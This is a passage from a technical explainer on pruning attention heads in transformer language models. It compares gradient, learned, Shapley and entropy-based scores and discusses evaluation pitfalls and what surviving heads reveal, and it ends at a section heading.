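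With a 95% threshold, accuracy must be at least 76%. Round 5 fails, so the result is the mask from round 4, which turns off 56 heads. With a 90% threshold, accuracy must be at least 72%. Round 5 passes and round 6 fails, so the result is the mask from round 5, which turns off 70 heads.

The script computes the accuracy and the next round's scores in the same pass over the data. The run with the 95% threshold therefore takes six passes, including one on the intact model. Removing one head at a time would take roughly 60 to 70 passes. In their 2022 experiments, Choenni and colleagues needed about four hours per language on one graphics processor to fine-tune mBERT and find a subnetwork, depending on the size of the training set.

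The numbers of disabled heads that Choenni and colleagues report in 2023 fit this pattern:

| Task | German | English | Spanish | French | Fifth language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrase) | 42 | 56 | 56 | 56 | Korean: 42 |
| XNLI (entailment) | 70 | 42 | 56 | 42 | Russian: 56 |
| MARC (product reviews) | 56 | 42 | 42 | 56 | Chinese: 84 |

Every number of pruned heads is a multiple of 14, so the runs probably lasted three to six successful rounds, though the paper doesn't give the number of rounds. Removing 10% of the *remaining* heads each time instead would give totals of 14, 27, 38, 48, 57 and so on, which don't match. Rounding down to 14 heads per round also fits the 2022 paper by Choenni and colleagues, which equates 20% of mBERT's heads with 28.

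#### Comparing the sizes of subnetworks

Pruning in steps of 14 heads makes small differences in size hard to interpret. If accuracy falls steadily as heads are removed, a result of 42 means that the model could lose between 42 and 55 heads before crossing the threshold, and a result of 56 means between 56 and 69. Two languages with these results could differ by as few as 1 head or as many as 27, and two languages with the same result could differ by up to 13.

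Thirteen of the 15 results in the table are either 42 or 56, so they are weak evidence of whether one language needs more heads than another. Choenni and colleagues describe the subnetworks as similar in size. The gap between Chinese and English on product reviews is harder to attribute to rounding, because results of 84 and 42 should mean a difference of at least 29 heads. That minimum assumes that accuracy falls steadily as heads are pruned and that the development set measures it precisely.

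Neither assumption is safe. SST-2's development set has 872 sentences, so an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The loop stops the first time performance falls below the threshold, even if the drop is due to chance and the next round would have passed. One unlucky measurement can therefore change the reported size by 14 heads or more.

The step size also affects comparisons of which heads survive. A subnetwork with 74 heads can include at most 73% of the heads in one with 102, however similar the two rankings are. It would be fairer to compare masks of equal size, or to go back to the last acceptable mask and remove heads one at a time from there. The second option would need at most 14 extra rounds if it kept the same removal order, since removing the next 14 heads was already too much.

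### How many heads can a model lose?

Michel and colleagues plotted performance as they removed heads in steps of 10%. The curves were nearly flat at first:

| Model and task | Heads removed without a noticeable loss |
|---|---|
| English-to-French translation model | 20%, or about 58 of 288 |
| BERT on MultiNLI | 40%, or about 58 of 144 |
| BERT on CoLA and MRPC | 50%, or 72 of 144 |
| BERT on SST-2 | Up to 60%, or about 86 of 144 |

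Performance dropped sharply beyond these points. Redundancy among heads would produce this pattern. As in the example with two heads, the first removals have little effect because other heads can supply the same information, but later removals hurt performance more because no substitute is left.

"Noticeable" is a judgment from the plots, so these percentages don't come from a 90% or 95% threshold. Prasanna and colleagues removed 78% of BERT's heads when they pruned only heads and accepted a 10% loss. Recomputing the scores each round may explain some of the gap, but the looser criterion could explain much of it.

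The 20% figure for the translation model covers three kinds of attention, which differ greatly in how many heads they can lose. Michel and colleagues pruned each kind separately, leaving the other two intact. With only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU, compared with 36 for the full model. But removing more than 60% of the heads in encoder-decoder attention ruined the translations. A ranking across the whole model should ideally reflect this difference, but the losses from each kind also add up when all three are pruned together.

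The flat part of the curve develops during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning on a smaller German-to-English model, with eight heads in each attention layer, after each epoch (one pass through the training data). After the first and second epochs, removing 10% of the heads lowered the BLEU score by about 10%, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score. Michel sees this pattern starting as early as the third epoch. Redundant heads in a trained model therefore don't show that a smaller model would have learned equally well, since the heads were not yet redundant early in training.

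#### What does this save?

When Michel and colleagues physically removed half of BERT's heads, its speed rose 17.5%, from 125 to 147 examples per second, in batches of 64. With one example at a time, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

The speedup is about as modest as expected, because attention accounts for roughly a third of the weights in BERT's layers, and half the heads therefore make up about a sixth. If computing time were proportional to the number of weights, removing that sixth would make the model 20% faster. Most of the remaining computation is in the feed-forward blocks, which head pruning doesn't change.

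On MultiNLI, the dataset used for the speed test, accuracy starts to fall after 40% of the heads are removed. By the same rough calculation, removing 40% would make the model at most about 15% faster.

### Pruning feed-forward blocks as well

Prasanna and colleagues extended the method to the feed-forward blocks, which they call MLPs. They gave the block in each layer its own mask variable, $\nu$:

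$$\mathrm{output} = \nu \, \mathrm{MLP}(z) + z$$

When $\nu$ is 0, only the block's input $z$ passes to the next step. A block's score is defined the same way as a head's, with $\nu$ in place of $\xi_h$, and one backward pass gives both kinds of score.

Each round removes the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring block. Once removing both would push the model below 90% of its original performance, the loop removes only heads, and then only blocks. Joint rounds remove a fixed quota of each, so the method never has to compare a head's score with a block's. That comparison would be awkward because one block has as many weights as 24 heads.

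The results show that heads and blocks can partly stand in for each other. The last column below follows from the fact that blocks hold about two-thirds of the weights in BERT's layers:

| What the loop could remove | Heads left | Blocks left | Layer weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 22% | 100% | 74% |
| Blocks only | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Both | 49% | 75% | 66% |

Prasanna and colleagues conclude that joint pruning is more efficient because it gives smaller subnetworks. Its subnetworks are clearly smaller than those from pruning heads alone, but on these averages they are barely smaller than those from pruning blocks alone.

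The first column matters more for interpretation because it shows that the number of heads a task "needs" depends partly on what else the experimenter removed. BERT needed about 32 heads with all its feed-forward blocks in place, but about 71 with a quarter of them removed. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer blocks has to rely more on its heads, which raises their importance.

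### Combining masks from several runs

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with a different random seed can produce a different mask. In 2022, Choenni and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure with four seeds for each language and took the union of the four subnetworks, which includes every head that at least one run kept.

The union can be much larger than any of the subnetworks that go into it. If each run removed 56 of 144 heads completely at random, the expected number removed by all four would be $144 \times (56/144)^4$, or about 3. The actual unions had between 13 and 37 heads off:

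| Arabic | Czech | Hindi | Italian | Norwegian | Russian | Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 27 | 37 |

None of these numbers is a multiple of 14, which is expected after combining several masks. The 2023 paper doesn't mention a union, and its numbers look like the results of single runs.

Taking the union helps avoid losing a useful head, but it makes subnetwork sizes even harder to compare. Estonian has almost three times as many pruned heads as Arabic. This could mean that parsing Estonian takes fewer heads, or just that the four Estonian runs agreed more about which heads to remove. Telling these apart would require the size of each run's mask before the union.

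Choenni and colleagues also tried stricter rules, such as the intersection, which keeps only the heads that all four runs kept, but these performed worse on the development set. A similar experiment by Prasanna and colleagues suggests how much an intersection can reduce accuracy. They kept only the heads and feed-forward blocks that survived in all five of their runs on a task. On SST-2, accuracy immediately after pruning was 54%, close to guessing, but it recovered to 84% when they restored the pretrained weights and fine-tuned the subnetwork again.

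### The risk of testing a mask on the data that chose it

Using one development set for scoring, stopping and testing, as the Hugging Face script does by default, biases the reported performance upwards.

Part of the bias comes from the stopping rule. The loop returns only masks that passed, so a subnetwork always keeps at least 90% or 95% of the original performance on the development set, but it may keep less on new data. On SST-2, for example, the 90% threshold is an accuracy of 83.7%. A mask with a true accuracy of 83.0% would still pass more than a quarter of the time, given the standard error on 872 sentences.

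The other part comes from the scores. A head that matters for a few unusual development examples gets a higher score than it would on other data, and pruning may remove a head that would have helped on other examples. Having only 144 switches and thousands of examples limits this kind of overfitting, but the small GLUE tasks have far fewer examples.

Prasanna and colleagues used GLUE's development sets to compute importance scores, decide when to stop pruning, and test the pruned models, because the test sets' labels aren't public. They considered this appropriate because they wanted to find out which parts of BERT are most and least useful for a particular sample, and they don't expect their subnetworks to generalize to other data. Test results obtained this way would be a poor basis for predicting how a pruned model performs in use.

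A reviewer raised the same objection to the one-head-per-layer test when Michel and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), the reviewer also calls the result for pruning across the whole model "much less surprising and exciting". The reviewer raised the paper's score after the team added the check on separate data.

The pruning curves carry less of this risk, since Michel and colleagues mostly computed the scores on training data and measured performance on other data. They did pick the 20% and 40% points after seeing the curves, but luck has little effect on a choice among about ten points on a flat part of the curve. In 2022, Choenni and colleagues used the development set to decide when to stop pruning, then ran their main tests on 74 other languages whose data they had not used in pruning.

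The safest approach is to compute the importance scores on part of the training set, use a development set to decide when to stop pruning, and leave the test set untouched until the mask is final. If a benchmark's test labels are hidden, researchers can hold back some of the training examples as a test set.

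## Do other ways of choosing heads work better?

The pruning loop works with any score that ranks heads, so researchers have tried many replacements for the gradient score. Several do better, especially when very few heads remain or when the model can keep training during pruning. When half or more of the heads remain, the advantage is usually small.

### Removing each head and measuring the damage

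The gradient score estimates the effect of switching off a single head, but ranking heads by the measured effect worked less well in two studies. Michel and colleagues found it slower and less accurate. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) ranked BERT's heads by the change in accuracy on four English tasks, which did much worse than a gradient-based method.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy is a coarse measure. Hao and colleagues scored heads on 200 examples, so each one accounts for half a percentage point. If removing a head changes only three or four answers, only a few scores are possible, and many of the 144 heads will tie. Scores based on the loss don't have this problem.

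Even with a larger test set, chance can affect how the heads are ranked. Suppose removing a useless head changes 100 of 10,000 answers, each equally likely to get better or worse. Chance alone would then typically change accuracy by 0.1 points, and with 144 such heads, removing a few of them would change it by 0.2 points or more. In the translation model, only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads had a significant effect when removed alone, so the order of the other 88 may have been mostly noise.

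Scoring heads by accuracy also lets gains and losses cancel. A head that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others scores zero, while the gradient score takes absolute values before combining examples and would rank it higher. Redundancy between heads affects both methods, and recomputing the scores after each round of pruning helps. This takes little compute with gradients, but repeating all the single removals would take over a hundred passes through the data each round.

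These comparisons don't show that using a derivative is better than actually removing heads. Removing each head, recording the change in loss on every example, and averaging the absolute values would avoid the coarseness and the cancellation, but it would still take far more compute than the gradient score.

### Removing heads at random

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) found in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* that pruning a large fraction of heads at random had limited effect on accuracy. They also found that the remaining heads compensated roughly equally during fine-tuning.

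Random pruning does much worse when the weights stay fixed. *Entropy Meets Importance* compares several rankings on BERT without retraining. The intact model averages 86.8 over eight GLUE tasks:

| Heads removed | Random | Smallest weights first | Lowest gradient score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 72.4 | 86.4 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 66.9 | 84.5 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 63.2 | 79.5 |

At 10%, the gradient score does barely better than random pruning, but at 50% it does almost ten points better. Removing the heads with the smallest weights works worse than removing heads at random, so the size of a head's weights is a poor guide to its usefulness.

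*Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A\* Search* (2021) studies how many heads can be removed from BERT without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy. In 100 random trials on an Amazon dataset, the most common result was about 30 heads removed, and almost no trial removed more than 80. A search through combinations of heads found a way to remove 96. Random trials can therefore greatly underestimate how many heads a model can lose.

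### Learning which heads to keep

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) learned which heads to keep during training. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1. Ideally, training would minimize the usual loss plus a penalty for every open gate (an L0 penalty), but the number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

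They solved this by making each gate random. Training draws a new value for every batch from a distribution that gives some probability to exactly 0 and some to exactly 1. It can adjust these probabilities smoothly, and the penalty becomes the expected number of open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate's probability of being open was close to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary mask.

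Voita and colleagues started from a trained English-to-Russian translation model and continued training its encoder with the gates added. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. On a simpler dataset of film and television subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25. They also put gates on all 144 heads in the encoder and decoder. The model did as well with 75 heads as with 144, and with 26 heads its score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model with the same 26-head layout, trained from scratch, reached only 28.4.

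Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of their translation model's heads without a noticeable loss. Much of the difference may come from the extra training, which lets the remaining heads adapt. The two teams also used different models and languages, so their results don't show which method picks better heads.

#### Choosing a fixed number of heads

A more direct comparison comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*. Their method learns a weight $w_h$ for each head and keeps exactly $K$ heads, where the user sets $K$. During training it works roughly as follows:

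1. Add random noise to each head's weight, giving $r_h$.
2. Make a soft choice of one head by giving each head a share $g_h$ of the selection:

$$g_h = \frac{e^{r_h/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\tau}}$$

3. Add $\log(1 - g_h)$ to each $r_h$, so that a head with a large share is less likely to get another. A share of 0.9 lowers $r_h$ by 2.3.
4. Repeat until there have been $K$ choices, and use each head's total share as its gate.

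The temperature $\tau$ starts high, which spreads the choices over many heads, and falls during training until the gates are nearly all 0 or 1. Because every step is smooth, gradient descent on the loss can train the weights.

Li and colleagues tested one version that leaves the model's own parameters fixed, as the gradient score does. They gave both methods the same number of gradient computations and recomputed the gradient scores during pruning:

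| Task | Heads left | Gradient score | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (BERT) | 24 of 144 | Below 50% accuracy | Above 70% accuracy |
| German-to-English translation | 24 of 72 | About 0 BLEU | Above 20 BLEU |

The learned selection has an advantage with redundant heads because it adjusts all the gates together and can learn to keep one of two interchangeable heads, while the gradient score rates each head separately. The methods differed most clearly once more than two-thirds of the heads were pruned. The subnetworks that Choenni and colleagues found in XLM-R kept at least 60 of 144 heads, so a learned selection would probably have improved them less than it would improve more heavily pruned ones.

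Training the model's parameters along with the gates worked even better. BERT's accuracy fell by 5.5% with only 12 heads left, and the translation model lost 4.2 BLEU with 4 of its 72 heads left. Joint training also takes less compute because it needs no extra pass through the training data after fine-tuning.

The L0 method performed about as well until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained, but the number of heads it kept was hard to control. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads in BERT from 30 to 11, and no value of $\lambda$ kept more than 117. To compare the methods at equal sizes, Li and colleagues had to add or remove a few heads by hand.

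Pruning can also start before training ends. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports removing up to three-quarters of a large translation model's heads early in training, with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU on Turkish-to-English translation. The pruned model ran 1.5 times as fast, but training took longer.

### Averaging the gradient between off and on

The gradient score uses the slope of the loss only where a head is fully on, so it can be far too low for an essential head, as in the earlier example of a confident classifier. Hao and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the gradient at several points between off and on.

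Their method scales all the attention weights in a layer, $A$, by a factor $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. For each head it computes

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h} \, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the probability of the correct label and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two matrices. The result is a score for every pair of tokens. Integrating a slope gives the total change, so for the confident classifier this approach would recover the full effect of the head.

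Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. To score a head's importance, they take its largest entry for each example and average these over the examples. Using only the largest entry could underrate a head that gathers a little information from many words.

They describe the method as competitive with the gradient score for pruning. With only 10% of the heads left, it reached about 60% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 40% for the gradient score. Always giving the most common answer gets 35%, so the model pruned by gradient score had lost nearly everything it had learned about the task.

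Twenty steps in each of BERT's 12 layers require 240 gradient computations per example, compared with one for the gradient score. An example of 128 tokens still took only about a second, so scoring 200 examples takes a few minutes.

### Separating helpful heads from harmful ones

A head can also get a high gradient score because it hurts the model's performance. This matters for a multilingual model fine-tuned in one language and used in others, since a head that helps in English may interfere in Chinese. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) looked for such heads using Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members.

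In their game, the players are the attention heads, and a coalition $A$ is the set of heads that are switched on. Its value is the model's accuracy with those heads, minus its accuracy with every head off:

$$V(A) = M(A) - M(\emptyset)$$

Imagine switching on the heads one at a time in a random order and crediting each head with the change in accuracy when it joins. A head's Shapley value, $\varphi_h$, is its average credit over all possible orders:

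$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\left[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\right]$$

where $A$ is the set of heads already on.

Suppose a model gets 50% of answers right with no heads, and 80% with head 1, head 2 or both. Removing either head alone doesn't change accuracy, so both would look useless if heads were ranked by single removals. Whichever head is added first raises accuracy by 30 points, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each head has a Shapley value of 15. A third head that always lowers accuracy by 2 points would have a value of −2.

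#### Making the calculation affordable

Computing exact Shapley values for XLM-R's 144 heads would require testing all $2^{144}$ subsets of heads. Held and Yang instead removed heads from the full model one by one in random orders, using two shortcuts.

They stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained. This saves time and gives more weight to what a head does in a mostly intact model, which is relevant for light pruning, but the results are no longer true Shapley values. In the example above, each redundant head would get less than 15 points, because the other would usually still be on when it was removed.

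The other shortcut was to stop sampling a head once it was clearly helpful. They judged this with a bound on the gap between a head's average measured effect, $\hat\mu$, and its true average, $\mu$:

$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of measurements, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $R$ is the range of possible effects, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With their settings of $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the last term is about $10.2/t$. Confirming that a head changes accuracy by one percentage point therefore takes more than 1,000 measurements.

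Even with these shortcuts, the calculation took several days on one graphics processor. Held and Yang estimate that it used about $3.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly 100 times as many as the gradient score.

#### What happened in each language

Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R base on English data only, once for XNLI and once for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They estimated Shapley values from 512 labeled development examples in each language and removed every head whose value was negative with high confidence. They found the same heads in each of three runs. They then measured accuracy on separate test data without retraining the model.

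The Shapley values also determined how many heads the other methods removed. On XNLI, that number was between 4 and 9, depending on the language. Average accuracy over the 15 languages was 73.6% for the full model, 75.2% after pruning by Shapley value, 74.1% after pruning by gradient score, and 70.1% after random pruning.

Shapley pruning raised XNLI accuracy in all 15 languages, and 12 of the gains were significant. Pruning by gradient score raised it in 11, but only three of those gains were significant, and accuracy in Greek fell significantly. In Chinese, both methods raised accuracy from 73.5% to 77.2%. Removing heads with low gradient scores can evidently help, even though the score isn't designed to find harmful heads.

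The methods differed more on part-of-speech tagging. Seven of the 13 languages had no heads with clearly negative values, so nothing was removed. These are the results for the other six:

| Language | Heads removed | Full model | Random | Gradient score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| Urdu | 4 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 69.5% |
| Greek | 4 | 71.5% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
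| Hindi | 2 | 73.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| French | 2 | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.1% | 82.6% |

In Chinese, even random pruning beat the full model, which suggests that many heads were lowering accuracy. Pruning by gradient score would tend to keep those heads, because the loss is sensitive to them. The Shapley values determined how many heads to remove (18), so the test doesn't show how well the gradient score would do with the number that suits it best. But removing fewer low-scoring heads would probably just leave accuracy near 50%.

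A signed gradient might find harmful heads with a fraction of the computation, and some later scores, such as LAHIS, keep the sign. Signed derivatives cancel when averaged over data that the model has been trained to fit, but this model had never trained on labeled Chinese examples, so its average derivatives on Chinese could be far from zero.

#### A head that helped only Swahili

On XNLI, the heads' Shapley values were strongly correlated across all the languages except Swahili. The fifth head in layer 6 had a positive value in Swahili and a strongly negative one in the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, this head linked the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live".

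Held and Yang suggest that the head detects an infrequent pattern in Swahili and mostly adds noise elsewhere. This is plausible, but one example is weak evidence for what a head does. Swahili also had the least pretraining data of these languages, so the head's unusual behavior could come from scarce data rather than Swahili grammar.

Held and Yang removed the four heads whose negative values marked them as harmful in English, then tested the pruned model on the other languages. For most languages, the gains on XNLI were similar to those from language-specific pruning, probably because the layer 6 head was among the four. Swahili accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.3%. This method couldn't be used for part-of-speech tagging because no head had a negative value in English.

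#### Shapley values for heavier pruning

Held and Yang also pruned the XNLI model step by step until no heads were left. Shapley values beat the gradient score by only 0.6 points on average across all pruning levels, but by 12.2 points with 44% of the heads left. The gradient score did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, though by then neither model was much better than guessing.

### Two recent scores

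#### Adding attention entropy

The combined score in *Entropy Meets Importance*, from October 2025, measures how widely a head spreads its attention by the entropy of its attention weights:

$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

This is zero if all the attention goes to one token and $\ln n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. The method rescales the gradient scores and entropies to run from 0 to 1, written $\hat I_h$ and $\hat H_h$, and combines them:

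$$S_h = a \hat I_h + (1 - a)(1 - \hat H_h)$$

A head with concentrated attention therefore gets a higher score. The idea is that such heads are often specialized, and that the gradient score can miss them. Entropy comes from the same forward pass as the gradient score, so it adds very little compute.

The paper's headline results are a 15.2% improvement in task performance and a doubling of stability, which measures how closely a pruned model matches the original. Both figures come from one case: CoLA with half of BERT's heads removed. The averages over five random seeds show a smaller benefit. The BERT columns below cover eight GLUE tasks, and the other two cover three multiple-choice tests on LLaMA-2 7B, a text-generating model that Meta released in 2023:

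| Heads removed | BERT, gradient | BERT, combined | LLaMA-2, gradient | LLaMA-2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.3 | 85.7 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| 20% | 84.8 | 84.5 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| 30% | 83.9 | 84.4 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 81.9 | 81.9 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 78.6 | 80.5 | 39.5 | 40.3 |

CoLA and SST-2 account for about 96% of BERT's gain with 50% of heads pruned. The combined score did slightly worse on three of the other six tasks. On CoLA, adding entropy spread the pruned heads across more layers, but normalizing the gradient scores by layer might have done the same.

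The combined score also has a setting, $a$, which the paper tunes for each task. This gives it an advantage over the plain gradient score, which has nothing to tune.

The results on LLaMA-2 are more consistent, with gains of one to two points until half the heads are pruned. With half pruned, the combined score did worse on two of the three tests. Guessing would average about 33. On tests of math problems and general knowledge, the paper reports an average relative gain of 14.7%. This supports using entropy with larger models, but LLaMA-2 is old by 2026 standards, and newer models may respond differently.

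#### Multiplying gradient norms

Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, recompute their score after every single removal. For each head, they measure the size of the gradient for its query, key and value matrices, average each size over examples, and multiply the three averages:

$$S_h = \mathbb{E}\|\nabla W_q\| \cdot \mathbb{E}\|\nabla W_k\| \cdot \mathbb{E}\|\nabla W_v\|$$

They take the gradient of the size of the model's output instead of the loss, so the score doesn't require labels. The number of heads removed below follows from the parameter counts they report:

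| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-R, identifying languages | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| ALBERT, entailment | 3 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, used here in its larger size. ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in every layer, so removing a head removes it from all 12 layers.

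With 81% of its heads pruned, BERT kept 93% of its accuracy, but its error rate tripled. XLM-R's error rate rose from 0.3% for the full model to 9% after pruning.

Guo and Sheridan compared their method with attention entropy, random pruning and reversed rankings, and it generally did best. They didn't test it against the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, so their comparison gives no evidence that it is better than that score. Recomputing the scores after each removal probably helps, but the older score could be recomputed too.

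The formula also has weaknesses. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output projection leaves the model unchanged but halves the score. If a head puts almost all its attention on the previous word, small changes to its queries and keys have almost no effect, so two of the three factors are close to zero however useful the head is. Voita and colleagues found that heads that attend to neighboring words were among the most important in their translation models.

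### Which method suits which purpose?

For compression, it is usually best to train the model and select its heads at the same time. The remaining heads may take on new functions, but this doesn't matter if the smaller model performs well. Li and colleagues' method also lets an engineer choose the exact number of heads in advance. If retraining takes too much compute, the gradient score is a good default for removing up to about a third of the heads. To remove more, it is worth the extra effort to learn which heads to keep while the model's weights stay fixed.

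When pruning is used for interpretation, the weights should stay fixed, because training can change the heads being studied. As Voita and colleagues removed more heads while training their model, some heads that had attended to neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations. The final subnetwork therefore partly reflects what the heads learned during pruning.

The gradient score suits comparisons across many tasks or languages, since it takes little enough computing to repeat with several random seeds. Shapley values are better for finding heads that interfere with a language, if a few days of computing time are available. Because the methods can rank heads differently, researchers drawing conclusions about particular heads should check that those heads also survive pruning with a second method.

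## Does surviving the pruning show that the model uses a head?

Researchers who use pruning to interpret a model often reason like this:

1. The subnetwork keeps 90% or 95% of the model's performance, so its heads are sufficient for the task.
2. The model can do without the pruned heads, so it doesn't need them.
3. The model therefore uses the surviving heads for the task, and not the pruned ones.

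The first two steps are reasonable as claims about the masked model, with all its other parts left on. Step 3 is a claim about the intact model, and it doesn't follow from them. If a building has two staircases, people can still reach the roof when one is closed, but that doesn't show that nobody was using the closed one.

### Do the surviving heads do better than others?

Prasanna and colleagues compared surviving heads with other heads on all nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds each. Their "good" subnetwork was what remained after they jointly pruned heads and feed-forward blocks. They also built two other subnetworks of the same size. They sampled the random one from the whole model and made the "bad" one from pruned components, adding randomly chosen survivors if there weren't enough pruned ones.

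They tested each subnetwork twice. The first test came straight after pruning, with the fine-tuned weights unchanged. For the second, they reset the weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned the subnetwork on its own. These are the averages for seven of the tasks:

| Task | Full BERT | Good, as pruned | Random, as pruned | Bad, as pruned | Good, retrained | Random, retrained | Bad, retrained |
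|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

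The scores for CoLA and STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, are correlations. The others are accuracies.

Without retraining, the good subnetworks clearly did best, so the importance scores pick out components that the fine-tuned model relies on more than average. Choosing and testing the masks on the same data inflates the gap somewhat, but probably not by 15 points on a dataset with hundreds of examples.

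Retraining removed much of the difference. Random subnetworks beat the good ones or came within two points of them on five of eight tasks, excluding WNLI, which is unreliable. Even the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over all nine tasks, compared with 0.68 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions and here started from pretrained word vectors called ELMo. When Prasanna and colleagues gave BERT random weights and masked it to the same size, it averaged only 0.52 after training, so the bad subnetworks must contain a lot of useful pretrained weights.

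The scores before retraining measure what a set of heads does in the fine-tuned model when the rest are off, while the scores after retraining measure what those heads can learn when training starts from the weights BERT had before fine-tuning. If a bad subnetwork learns MultiNLI well, that isn't evidence that the original model used those heads for MultiNLI, but it counts against the stronger claim that only the surviving heads contain what BERT needs to learn the task.

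Asiaee also saw fine-tuning hide differences between selection methods in an image classifier. After removing three-quarters of the units in the last feed-forward block and training for ten epochs, random selection reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the original model. Five deliberate selection methods did no better than random. Each result came from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but accuracy after retraining evidently doesn't distinguish these methods.

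#### How much do the comparison subnetworks overlap?

The BERT experiment is a weaker test of heads than it looks, because the good and bad subnetworks share many feed-forward blocks. On average, joint pruning kept about 71 of 144 heads and 9 of 12 blocks. A bad subnetwork of the same size can take all its heads from the pruned ones, but only three of its nine blocks, so the other six must also be in the good subnetwork. Blocks hold most of the weights in BERT's layers, and sharing them probably helped the bad subnetworks.

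Smaller subnetworks overlap less. For most tasks, the components that survived in all five runs held only 10% to 26% of the model's weights. After retraining, random and bad subnetworks of the same size did about as well as these survivors on six of the nine tasks. On MultiNLI, for example, the consistent survivors scored 0.76, the random components 0.75 and the bad ones 0.77. But on CoLA the scores were 0.49, 0.15 and 0.13, and on STS-B they were 0.80, 0.12 and 0.13. So on some tasks, it matters which components remain once few enough are left.

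### Would another run keep the same heads?

If a task needed particular heads, they should survive pruning whichever random seed is used. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement between their five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. If half the heads survive in each run, two runs will agree on about 50% of the heads by chance, and these kappa values correspond to agreement on about 58% to 66%.

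They also report no significant similarity between the five masks under Cochran's Q test. But that test compares how many heads survive in each run, not which ones, so the kappa values are better evidence.

Their explanation is that most heads have low importance scores in any given round, so the loop could remove any of them with about equal success. Suppose 80 heads have nearly the same low score and the loop removes 14. Small differences between fine-tuning runs determine which 14 are removed, and those removals affect the scores in the next round. A head can therefore survive in one run but not in another without being more useful in the first.

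Masks from different seeds may also disagree because the fine-tuned models themselves differ. The seed sets the starting weights of the output layer that fine-tuning adds to BERT, so each run produces a different model, and two such models might really use different heads for the same task. Low agreement between seeds is therefore evidence against the claim that a task depends on certain heads, but it doesn't show whether each mask correctly describes its own model. One could test this by fine-tuning a model once and pruning it several times, computing the scores on a different sample of the data each time. If the masks still disagreed, near-ties between heads would be the likely cause.

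Some heads will survive every run by luck. If each of five runs kept a random half of 144 heads, four or five heads would survive all five. A list of consistent survivors is informative only if it is clearly longer than chance would produce.

### A used head can be dispensable

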